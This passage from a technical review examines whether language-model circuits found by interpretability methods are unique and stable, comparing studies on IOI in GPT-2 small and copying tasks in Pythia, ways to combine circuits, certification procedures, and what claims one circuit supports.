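Mahale used the same agreement measures and concluded that different circuits do not behave alike. The circuits came from the large grid of analysis choices for IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale recorded whether each circuit answered each prompt correctly and compared the results between pairs of circuits. On average, two circuits disagreed on 39.7% of prompts, and kappa was 0.015. Mahale argues that the search is not just choosing among circuits with identical behaviour, because such circuits would be interchangeable on individual prompts.

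| | Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying a word | IOI |
| What varied between circuits | Words in the prompts | Seven analysis choices, including ablation and metric |
| Search | ACDC, one threshold per model | EAP and close relatives, 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Average accuracy | 0.88 to 0.96 in the four larger models | 0.51 to 0.95, depending on circuit size |
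| Accuracy from guessing | About 0 | 0.5 |
| Kappa | Near 0 (same band), 0.15 to 0.27 (different bands) | 0.015 |

The studies differ mainly in which circuits they compared. Pairs of Mahale's many ten-edge circuits disagreed on 47.8% of prompts, close to the 50% expected if both circuits answered at random. Circuits that answer nearly at random don't perform the task, so comparing them can't show whether the model has one mechanism or two, and it can't count against a claim about equally faithful circuits.

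Mahale's results for accurate circuits are more relevant. At circuit sizes where average accuracy reached 95%, raw agreement rose to 92%, but kappa stayed below 0.05. If those circuits were all scored on the same prompts, their errors were almost unrelated.

Mahale states that the seed selects the prompts, but not whether both circuits in a pair were scored on the same ones. The grid has five seeds and two prompt variants, so only about one pair in ten would match on both. If each circuit was scored on its own prompts, the other nine pairs would have a kappa of about zero whatever the circuits did, and the average would be roughly a tenth of the true value. A true kappa of 0.15, the lower end of the range for circuits from different bands on the copying task, would appear as 0.015. This match may be a coincidence, but Mahale could check whether mismatched prompts lowered the average by recalculating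 kappa for pairs with the same seed and prompt variant.

The two studies' measurements therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. Circuits that do the copying task well also work on other words, and Mahale's data don't contradict this. Mahale's circuits often give different answers, but their quality varies so much that this would happen even if some of them were fragments of one mechanism. Both studies report almost no agreement beyond chance for at least some pairs of circuits, but both may have got this result by comparing answers to different prompts. Neither study copied activations from one circuit into another.

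Mahale has pre-registered a smaller version of the grid on Pythia-160M, which Makou and colleagues also used, but had not run it by August 2026. It will use IOI and the same selection rules, so it will test whether Mahale's result holds in a second model but won't explain why the two studies differ.

### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would compare only circuits that perform the same task in the same model and pass the same edge-level test. For IOI in GPT-2 small, researchers could start with the DiscoGP circuits found with different seeds and discard any that don't meet a fixed standard for accuracy or KL divergence. They would then run every remaining circuit on the same large set of new prompts, using the same ablation.

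Kappa is of little use when circuits make almost no errors, so the comparison should use the right name's lead in each circuit's output on each prompt. If two circuits do the same computation, these leads should rise and fall together across prompts. Under resample ablation, even a single circuit's leads change somewhat when the corrupted prompts change. This limits how closely two circuits can be expected to agree, so the comparison should also measure how closely each circuit agrees with itself across different sets of corrupted prompts.

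Whether two circuits share intermediate steps requires a separate test. Researchers would run circuit A on one prompt and circuit B on another, copy an activation from a middle layer of B into A, and check whether A's answer changes as it does when the activation comes from A run on the second prompt. The activation would have to come from a component that both circuits use, in a layer well before the answer is complete. Success at several such points would be good evidence that the circuits pass the same information through the same stages. If the circuits agreed on every prompt but these swaps failed, they would more likely be computing the same result in different ways.

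## How can a family of circuits be sampled, combined and reported?

A circuit family is a set of circuits for one task that come from several discovery runs and all pass the same faithfulness test. Researchers can use a family to compare what different circuits compute. To build one, they must decide what to vary between runs, which circuits to include, and whether to publish the circuits separately or merge them into a single set of edges.

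### What each way of sampling finds

| What varies between runs | Circuits it tends to find | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Those an ordinary user of the method would get | Circuits the search seldom reaches |
| Prompts, by bootstrap | Those that differ in edges near the cut-off | Alternatives the method passes over on every sample |
| Settings or method | Those other researchers might publish | Some may perform a different task |
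| Penalty for reusing edges (repulsion) | Those far from earlier circuits | How often an ordinary run would find each one |

If a search is repeated with different random seeds and an edge appears in 12 of 20 runs, the next run has roughly a 60% chance of selecting it. But that chance depends on the search as well as the model. Suppose a model contains two equally good circuits and the search finds one of them in only 5% of runs. Twenty runs have a 36% chance of missing that circuit, and it takes 59 runs to bring the chance below 5%.

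Bootstrapping the prompts mostly reveals near-ties between edge scores. EAP-IG scores each edge while all the others are in place, so a new sample rarely uncovers an edge that matters only after another is removed. A less noisy score such as CEAP can make bootstrap circuits more alike, but it does not change how many circuits the model contains.

Varying the settings covers the choices that different research teams would make. But a new ablation can change what the circuit has to compute, so every circuit needs to pass one common test before it joins the family. Mahale's grid had no common test, and more than half of its circuits had passed a test that almost nothing failed.

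Repulsion finds the most distant circuits, but its penalty steers the search away from common edges, so edge frequencies in these circuits do not estimate how often an ordinary run would select each edge. Researchers can run the search with different seeds to estimate those frequencies and use repulsion to find how far apart two faithful circuits can be, but they should not pool the two sets of circuits.

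Frequencies from a few runs are also imprecise. If an edge appears in three out of three runs, its true frequency could still be as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level. The lower limit is 86% for 20 out of 20 runs and 97% for 100 out of 100. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. These numbers of runs are enough to detect differences in average overlap, but not to establish that a particular edge is nearly always present.

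### Five circuits, four rules

Researchers combine circuits in four main ways. The intersection keeps edges found in every circuit, a majority vote keeps those found in more than half, and the union keeps those found in at least one. Inclusion frequency records the share of circuits that contain each edge, without setting a cut-off for which edges to keep.

In this invented model, every route to the answer starts with edge A. Edge B then leads to C, D or E, and edge F leads to G, which makes four routes. Each complete route raises the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 3. Another edge, H, lowers the lead by 9, so the full model's lead is 4 × 3 − 9 = 3. Five discovery runs return these circuits:

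| Run | Edges | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 3 |
| 2 | A, B, D | 3 |
| 3 | A, B, E | 3 |
| 4 | A, F, G | 3 |
| 5 | A, F, G | 3 |

All five circuits match the full model's lead exactly, and their average pairwise overlap is 0.37. The inclusion frequencies are 1.0 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.4 for F and G, and 0.2 for C, D and E.

| Rule | Edges kept | Complete routes | Lead | Matches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
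| Intersection | A | 0 | 0 | no |
| Majority vote | A, B | 0 | 0 | no |
| Frequency of at least 0.4 | A, B, F, G | 1 | 3 | yes, but B is unnecessary |
| Union | A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 4 | 12 | right answer, lead four times too large |

The majority vote fails because the three circuits that use B each continue from it differently. B gets three votes, but C, D and E get only one each, so the combined circuit contains a path that stops at B. The union contains all four routes but not H, which no run selected, so it passes a test of accuracy but fails a test of logit difference.

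Inclusion frequencies preserve more information than the other rules, but turning them into a circuit requires a cut-off. Here a cut-off of 0.4 works and one of 0.6 does not, but the frequencies alone could not have shown this. They also don't show which edges occur together, although F and G always do and C and D never do. The frequencies depend on how duplicates are counted. Counting the identical circuits from runs 4 and 5 only once raises B to 0.75 and lowers F and G to 0.25.

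The rules can fail completely when two circuits share no edges. Suppose edges P and Q form one circuit, R and S form another, and each circuit does the task perfectly on its own. If one run returns the first circuit and another returns the second, the intersection and the majority vote are both empty. The union contains all four edges, each with a frequency of 0.5. If a third run returns P and Q again, the vote selects only those two edges, and its result doesn't show that a second circuit exists.

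Taking a majority vote over more runs makes this problem worse. If the search finds P and Q in 60% of runs, a vote over five runs selects them 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 runs selects them 98% of the time. The combined circuit becomes almost perfectly repeatable, but it almost always omits R and S, which the model still contains.

A combined edge set is therefore a new circuit and needs its own faithfulness test, even if every circuit that went into it was faithful. The test should preferably use prompts that none of the runs used. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to circuits from all five word conditions kept only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy on the copying task, while edges found in at least three conditions recovered almost all of it. On subject–verb agreement, Makou and colleagues found that edges present in at least three of five circuits recovered between 99.6% and 103.8%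 of the original circuits' accuracy, depending on the model.

### A five-point gain from voting

Makou and colleagues also combined the three circuits they found for each model and word condition on the copying task. They report that majority voting raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Transfer efficiency, which measures whether a band's edges help as much on other words, changed by at most 0.012. They infer that most differences between the three circuits are noise from the search.

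In a summary table, however, the same paper attributes the gain to union circuits. The overlaps reported for Pythia-1.4B imply that the union of three circuits has 70% to 80% more edges than a typical single circuit, while the majority set has slightly fewer. A five-point improvement from the smaller majority set would be good evidence that voting removes noise, but the same improvement from the union might come from its extra edges alone.

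### Combining scores before choosing edges

Researchers can also merge the edge scores from several methods or samples and then select one circuit. Two teams did this in a 2025 competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a standard set of models and tasks for comparing methods. Three teams entered eight circuit-discovery methods (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

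The organizers tested each method at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and plotted faithfulness against size. They measured faithfulness by logit difference, on a scale where 1 matches the full model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1, so lower is better. A CPR above 1 is possible only if some circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. Such circuits worsen CMD, which makes it closer to faithfulness in the usual sense.

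Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. They tried the mean, maximum and minimum of each edge's scores. The maximum works like a union, since one high score is enough to include an edge, and the minimum works like an intersection. The mean gave the best results. The table shows averages over three cases: IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Qwen-2.5 and multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5.

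| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Mean of the three EAP variants | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge Pruning, started from EAP-IG scores | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Mean of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three related methods did not raise average CPR. It helped on IOI in both models, but on multiple-choice questions CPR fell from 1.15 to 0.79. Adding Edge Pruning, which searches differently, did raise average CPR. CMD stayed at 0.03, so the combined method's circuits favor the right answer more strongly but do not match the model more closely.

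Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used the bootstrap to decide which edges to keep. An edge's EAP-IG score is positive if the edge helps the model do the task and negative if it hinders the model. Over ten samples of prompts, 9.1% of edges switched sign at least once for IOI in GPT-2 small, and 6.5% did for multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. The team drew ten bootstrap samples, calculated a confidence interval for each edge's average score, and discarded edges whose interval did not lie clearly on one side of zero.

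| Model and task | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, easy science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

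On these validation prompts, the filter improved CPR in all six cases but worsened CMD in four, so Nikankin and colleagues used it only when aiming for a high CPR. CMD may have worsened because many weak edges can matter together even if none is certain. For example, 100 edges that each have a score of 0.01 with an error of 0.02 contribute about 1 in total, though none is clearly positive. Arad and colleagues describe filtering unstable components as particularly effective, which is more true of CPR than of the match to the full model.

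The filter also passes more edges than a true 95% interval would. The spread of an edge's average across bootstrap samples already estimates the error in that average, but the team's formula divides this spread by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples, which makes the interval about a third of the proper width. With enough bootstrap samples, the interval would shrink to almost nothing and nearly every edge would pass.

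Both teams measured performance, not whether repeated runs of their combined methods agree.

### How Certified Circuits works

*Certified Circuits* turns voting into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. It can use any discovery method as its base and works as follows:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, independently of the others.
2. Run the base method on what remains.
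3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component or edge appears.
4. Certify an edge as "in" if the evidence shows that its inclusion probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and as "out" if its probability of exclusion does.
5. Abstain on all other edges and leave them out of the circuit.

The guarantee concerns small changes to the dataset. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples. The change has no effect on a run that happens to delete all of them, which has probability p^r. It can therefore shift an edge's inclusion probability by at most 1 − p^r. An edge that starts above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − p^r) is at least 1/2, which gives

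r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

This covers one changed example when τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the main setting for images. Raising p to 0.99 extends it to 59 changed examples.

*Certified Circuits* states that the certified circuit provably remains unchanged, but the proof shows only that a certified edge would still appear in more than half of the runs, not that it would clear the 0.95 threshold again. Someone who repeated the procedure on the edited dataset might therefore have to abstain on that edge. The guarantee also does not cover edges on which the procedure first abstained, and some of these could enter the circuit after an edit. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence for one base method with fixed settings, and it does not address faithfulness.

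Large radii require deleting almost all the prompts. The GPT-2 small experiments used 100 prompts per task, so at p = 0.99 a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs keep none. Edges still passed thresholds of 0.85 and above, which would be impossible if empty runs contributed no votes. The code must either redraw empty samples, which departs from the procedure in the proof, or assign them a default circuit, which gives that circuit's edges votes without evidence.

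The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary EAP-IG circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for EAP-IG. On Greater-Than, the figures were 1% and 4%. The comparison somewhat favours certification, because the researchers tried nine combinations of p and τ and reported the best one for each task.

Certification beat a plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs on all five image datasets, so the high threshold adds something beyond averaging. But a circuit can score higher by differing from the model. On one set of difficult photographs, the full model gets 7% right and the certified circuits get 94%. Each circuit covers one class of object and is tested only on images of that class, so removing evidence for other classes raises its score. A circuit that is right where the model is wrong may be useful, but it does not reproduce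 the model's behaviour.

### Why stability is not uniqueness

The overlap of 0.973 between certified circuits comes from 40 seeds on each of 100 image classes. The seeds affect only which examples each run deletes. Each certified circuit summarizes 1,000 runs, so an inclusion frequency near 0.95 has a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points, and two seeds can disagree only about components very close to the threshold. The overlap shows that 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the frequencies precisely, and it would approach 1 with more runs. *Certified Circuits* describes the procedure as "stable by construction".

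Agreement across runs is not evidence that a circuit is unique, as the model with two separate circuits, P–Q and R–S, shows. Suppose the base method is ACDC, which visits edges in a fixed order and, in this model, always keeps P and Q. Deleting prompts makes no difference, so all 1,000 runs agree. The procedure certifies P and Q as in and R and S as out, although R and S perform the task equally well. If the base method instead picks each circuit half the time, the procedure abstains on all four edges and returns an empty circuit. Neither certified result shows that the model contains two working circuits.

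In *ScrubID*, Uyar (2026), an independent researcher, proposes reporting redundancy and stability separately. The scores are not an established standard. The redundancy score is the largest Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) between any two of the smallest faithful circuits in a pool of candidates. The stability score is the average overlap between the circuits that five repeated runs select. Uyar counts redundancy of at least 0.5 or stability below 0.6 as a failure.

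Uyar tested the redundancy and stability scores on small artificial systems with known numbers of interchangeable copies of a mechanism. With one copy, redundancy was 0 and stability was 1. With two or four copies, redundancy rose to 0.67 but stability remained at 1, because repeated runs all found the same one of several equally good circuits.

The results for GPT-2 small are less informative because the scores aren't corrected for chance. Uyar's IOI circuits contained 124 of 156 attention heads and MLP blocks on average, and their redundancy score was 0.36. Random sets of that size would score about 0.34. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, the circuits averaged 93 components, with a redundancy of 0.59 and a stability of 0.41. Random sets of that size would score about 0.58 and 0.42. The scores may be so close to chance because the candidate pool includes random subsets of components.

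### Reporting stability

Méloux and colleagues recommend a bootstrap analysis of at least 100 resamples for every circuit. They recommend reporting the average pairwise overlap and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which corresponds to two circuits of equal size sharing about 89% of their edges. They also recommend that researchers justify their settings, test alternatives, and check how the circuit changes with the strength of the corruption.

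The threshold is hard to meet. Of the eight combinations of model and task that Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped, only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement reached 0.8, and that circuit had a single edge. Even the fairly accurate IOI circuits in GPT-2 small fell below the threshold. A fixed threshold is also stricter for small circuits, because replacing one edge lowers their overlap more than it does for large circuits.

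The coefficient of variation can make bad circuits look stable. On IOI, it is 0.08 for the mostly wrong Llama-3.2-1B circuits and 0.27 for the much better GPT-2 small circuits, because it divides by the average error, which is much lower for GPT-2 small. Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately avoids this problem.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest replacing the single circuit with a probability distribution over circuits, with the bootstrap circuits as a first approximation. Such a distribution describes how the circuits found by one method vary across samples of prompts. It would assign zero probability to a faithful circuit that the method never selects, so a circuit's probability under this distribution is not the probability that the circuit is correct.

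Computing time depends heavily on the method. *Certified Circuits* saves each image's scores and reuses them, so 1,000 runs on one image class take 2.4 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as a single run. This works for methods that score examples separately, but ACDC and Edge Pruning have to repeat the whole search for each run. Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for 75 ACDC circuits, or roughly ten GPU-hours each. At that rate, 100 bootstrap resamples would take about 1,000 GPU-hours for one model and one task.

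Published software can make the reporting itself easier. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues, for example, saves the score of each component in one record with the model, task, method and settings. With similar records of the edges from every run, a report on a circuit family could state:

- the number of runs, including those whose circuits failed the faithfulness test
- what varied between runs (seed, prompts, settings or a repulsion penalty) and what stayed fixed, including the order of visits in ACDC
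- the test for admission to the family, with its metric, ablation, prompts, pass mark and the edges it keeps, plus the score of an empty circuit for comparison
- the size of each circuit and the spread of pairwise overlaps, next to the overlap expected by chance at those sizes
- the inclusion frequency of every edge, along with the individual circuits, so that readers can see which edges occur together
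- how closely the circuits agree on the same new prompts, and how faithful any combined circuit is on those prompts
- the computing time per run and in total

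## What may be claimed from one returned circuit?

A discovery run returns a set of edges and a faithfulness score. Papers often turn this into a statement such as "this is the IOI circuit", which combines several claims that need different evidence. The table lists five claims about a circuit, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a second faithful circuit would change |
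|---|---|---|
| The circuit can do the task when everything else is ablated | Faithfulness on new prompts in an edge-level test | Nothing |
| Removing the circuit breaks the task | Complement accuracy near guessing, and much less damage from removing random edges | Nothing |
| The intact model uses the circuit | Measurements of what its edges contribute when nothing is ablated | The model may use either circuit, both or neither |
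| No other circuit does the task | An exhaustive search or a proof | The claim is false |
| The circuit shows the model's algorithm | Evidence of normal use, and tests of intermediate steps against rival algorithms | The claim is in doubt unless both circuits take the same steps |

The two weakest claims can be true of a circuit whether or not it is unique. Both are true of the subject–verb agreement circuits found by Makou and colleagues. On average, these circuits keep 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy, depending on the model, and removing them leaves an accuracy of at most 0.89%.

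Claims about removal are easy to overstate, because a set of edges can be necessary even if no single edge in it is. Chen and colleagues removed edges of their three-edge IOI sheaf from an otherwise intact GPT-2 small. Accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher when they removed any one edge, but fell to about 31% when they removed any two. Testing one edge at a time would have suggested that none of them matters. The result is also odd because the three edges form a chain from the input to the output. Removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the damage from removing another must come through other routes.

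The damage caused by removing edges or neurons doesn't show what they contribute, either. Zeroing the 12 neurons that Yavuz chose for questions about capitals also weakened the right answer on ten new questions, even though the neurons' values hardly depend on the question.

Normal use needs evidence from the intact model. The three-edge sheaf, for example, relies on a head that normally lowers the right name's score.

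Even a unique circuit would not show which algorithm the network uses. In one tiny XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 error-free circuits, which had an average of about 536 possible logic-gate interpretations each. A circuit for a language model may also combine mechanisms that serve different prompts. Rai and colleagues therefore treat their circuits as hypotheses about mechanisms, even though they find separate circuits for different groups of prompts.

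### How published circuits compare with the ideal

Researchers were testing claims of this kind before the recent work on multiple circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, defined an ideal circuit as one that matches the model's performance, contains everything the task needs and has no redundant edges. They turned this ideal into three statistical tests:

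- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the prompts.
- **Independence:** With the circuit removed, the remaining model's score should no longer be related to the full model's score from prompt to prompt.
- **Minimality:** Every edge should matter more than edges that are presumably useless. To find out how much useless edges matter, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing an edge from them.

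The tests were applied to four circuits found by hand and to two models with known circuits, compiled from short programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

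The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the size of the difference, so even a circuit that always scores only slightly below the model fails. Passing the equivalence or independence test is limited evidence, because it means only that the test found no problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real problem.

Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges, or about half of the Greater-Than circuit's, did not change faithfulness. These circuits are therefore not minimal, and each contains at least one smaller circuit that is equally faithful.

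Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the full model. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because a random circuit of that size will probably lack some edges that the task needs.

The results of the removal tests also depended on the ablation method. Removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than ablating the whole model with resampling, but not with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

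The later paper *Certified Circuits* provides a guarantee about changes to the dataset. It also cites a 2026 method by Hadad and colleagues for proving that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. Neither guarantee rules out other faithful circuits.

### One realisation, one sample or one estimate

Chen and colleagues describe a returned circuit as "one valid realisation among many". They consider circuits meaningful and causally relevant, but not *the* mechanism behind a task. Their best argument is that there are sheaves that pass the usual tests but share few edges. They also found that changing only the names in IOI prompts changed the circuits that EAP returned, and that the overlap fell as the circuits grew. If IOI had one privileged mechanism, they argue, irrelevant names should not affect the result. But sampling noise could explain this second finding, since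 larger circuits include more edges with nearly tied scores.

The 20 sheaves from the penalized IOI search share only 11 edges, but those 11 edges alone score over 90%. The other 900 or so edges in a typical sheaf therefore add less than ten percentage points. The sheaves look more like one small core with different additions than 20 separate mechanisms.

Chen and colleagues reply that the model can do without the core. They banned the three edges of their smallest sheaf, searched separately on ABBA and BABA prompts, and found sparse, working circuits for each. But the right name always comes first in ABBA prompts and second in BABA prompts, so a circuit could solve either set by position without detecting which name is repeated. On a mixture of the two, where position doesn't help, the ban kept DiscoGP from finding a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. For the full task, the evidence therefore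 favours many circuits built around a few shared edges, at least among the circuits this search can find.

Makou and colleagues instead think that discovery methods sample from a class of interchangeable subgraphs that carry out one computation. Their main evidence is that circuits found with rare words also work on common words, and vice versa. They also found that 87% to 93% of the edges specific to one word condition, depending on the model, appeared in just one of three runs. Of the edges shared by all five conditions, 57% to 82% appeared in all three runs. In a separate ranking by EAP-IG, most of the condition-specific edges fell beyond the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, while the shared edges typically ranked well inside it.

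This suggests that the variable edges are mostly marginal, but they aren't necessarily noise. An edge with a good substitute can also get a low EAP-IG score, because changing it alone has little effect. Low-ranked edges could therefore come from real alternative routes or from an unstable search.

Part of the disagreement between the two papers, which share an author, Jingcheng Niu, is over the definition of "different mechanisms". Chen and colleagues call two circuits different mechanisms if their edges differ enough, while Makou and colleagues require a difference in what the circuits do. If two routes carry the same information between the same stages, Chen and colleagues would count them as two mechanisms and Makou and colleagues would count them as one.

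In their statistical work, Méloux and colleagues avoid this question by treating the circuit as an estimate that needs an error bar. An edge's average effect over a defined set of prompt pairs has a single value, even if the model contains many faithful circuits. The circuit is less well defined because it also depends on the rule used to select edges from those averages. Researchers can compute an error bar without settling the dispute about mechanisms, but the error bar can shrink to zero even when other faithful circuits exist.

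### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues consider whether uniqueness matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. They cite a dispute over a method that searches a network for parts that match the variables of a proposed algorithm. Critics objected that the method's interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, which would misrepresent the mechanism. Its developers replied that its explanations still support prediction and control.

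*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) connects this view to constructive empiricism, a position in philosophy of science. Constructive empiricists accept a theory because it predicts what people can observe, without claiming that it correctly describes what they cannot observe. The paper regards competing circuits as a normal result of reasoning from finite evidence. But more data of the same kind may not help. In the tiny networks, researchers tested every circuit on the whole task and many still passed, so the criteria were too weak to distinguish among them.

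Méloux and colleagues compare equally faithful circuits to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different entities but make identical predictions. The comparison is imperfect because two circuits with different edges can suggest different results for the same ablation. This can matter in practice. If a model has two independent circuits for a task, either one is enough to predict the model's answers, but someone who wants to stop the behaviour has to disable both. Knowing that a circuit is unique, or at least having a full list of alternatives, is therefore more important for control than for prediction.

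Anyone who wants a unique explanation needs stricter criteria. One option is to choose the smallest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest making fuller use of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. It requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving out any component. They also recommend testing an explanation against several criteria at once. Stricter requirements should rule out some circuits, but those that remain may be much larger and harder to understand. Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

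### Would two analysts file the same statement?

Mahale tested a practical consequence of multiplicity. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that describes the system's general logic. If a provider based that description on a circuit, a second analyst with the same model and tools should find a compatible circuit.

To test this, Mahale used a fixed program to convert each of the 7,561 IOI circuits from the grid of analysis choices into a short standard statement. The main version for the person overseeing the system gives the part of the model where the circuit is concentrated (early, middle or late layers) and its size class (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then counted the pairs of circuits that led to different statements.

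The circuits led to nine different statements, and in 73.2% of circuit pairs the two statements differed. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", accounted for 41.1% of circuits, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", accounted for 28.5%.

Under Mahale's acceptance rule, an analyst lists every defensible combination of settings, runs them all and converts the circuits into statements. The evidence is acceptable at tolerance α if the most common statement has a share of at least 1 − α. Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20% in advance, so the lowest passing share was 80%. The IOI evidence failed at all three tolerances, and using simpler statements did not make it pass.

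| Statement and comparison | Pairs that disagree | Share of commonest statement |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and size | 73.2% | 41.1% |
| Layers and size, same evaluation metric | 59.4% | varies by metric |
| Layers only | 57.3% | 47.9% |
| Simplest version for a person affected by a decision | 39.5% | 72.9% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% | varies by size |

The two most common statements can both be true, although Mahale says they contradict each other. A ten-edge circuit in the late layers could lie entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit concentrated in the early layers. This is why comparing circuits of equal size is more informative than the headline figure.

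The 27.1% figure is an average over very different groups. Mahale's breakdown by size is for statements that keep the size class, which disagree in 27.5% of equal-sized pairs. Ten-edge circuits make up 53% of these pairs and disagree 45% of the time, but their average accuracy on the task is barely above chance. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges make up another 40% and never disagree, but that means little because random circuits of those sizes also produce a single statement. The best evidence comes from the remaining 8% of pairs, whose circuits have between 20 and 2,000 edges and disagree about 46% of the time. Accuracy varies in this group too, so the result would be stronger if it included only circuits that perform the task well.

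The test covers only one small model and one task, as Mahale acknowledges, and GPT-2 small completing sentences about names would not count as a high-risk system. The result may also depend on how Mahale turned circuits into statements, although changing the size classes barely affected it, with disagreement staying between 70% and 77%. A more serious problem is that the statements describe a circuit's location and size, while the Act requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Two circuits in different layers could both find the names and discard the repeated one. A statement about those steps might be more or less stable than one about layers.

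The acceptance rule also measures only agreement, so a statement vague enough to fit every circuit would pass, as would a false statement produced by a bias that all the methods share. Mahale requires analysts to publish the conversion program and cite a source for every setting, which makes it harder to choose a convenient range but doesn't prevent it. The rule is most useful for rejecting unstable evidence, and a pass should not count as proof that the statement is correct.

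### Rewriting "this is the IOI circuit"

The pair of IOI sheaves with the least overlap in the study by Chen and colleagues can serve as an example. Suppose a researcher has the smaller one and wants to describe it accurately. The evidence supports this version:

GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on every IOI prompt tested when 1,158 of its 32,491 edges are kept and the rest are set to zero. When only those 1,158 edges are removed, the model is right on 46% of prompts, slightly below chance. Another set of 1,289 edges gives nearly the same results and shares 96 edges with the first. We do not know how much the intact model relies on either set, or whether both sets reach the answer by the same steps.

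The new version uses "a set" because at least one alternative exists. It also specifies the ablation. Its claim is limited to the ranking of two names because Chen and colleagues measured only accuracy. It omits "responsible for", which would imply that the intact model uses these edges.

A researcher who ran the search only once would have to replace the sentence about the other set with "We did not look for alternatives." Further experiments could support stronger wording. If measurements in the intact model showed that these edges raise the correct name's score, the researcher could say the model uses them. If copying activations from one sheaf into the other had the expected effects, the researcher could say the two share those intermediate steps.

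The claim should also be limited to GPT-2 small. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that an attention head's position within its layer is arbitrary, so a list of heads or edges can't simply be carried over to another model. Functions may carry over better. Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training seeds each. In all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions were less consistent. A researcher could therefore reasonably test whether other models have heads that copy the right name, but should not expect to find them in the same positions.
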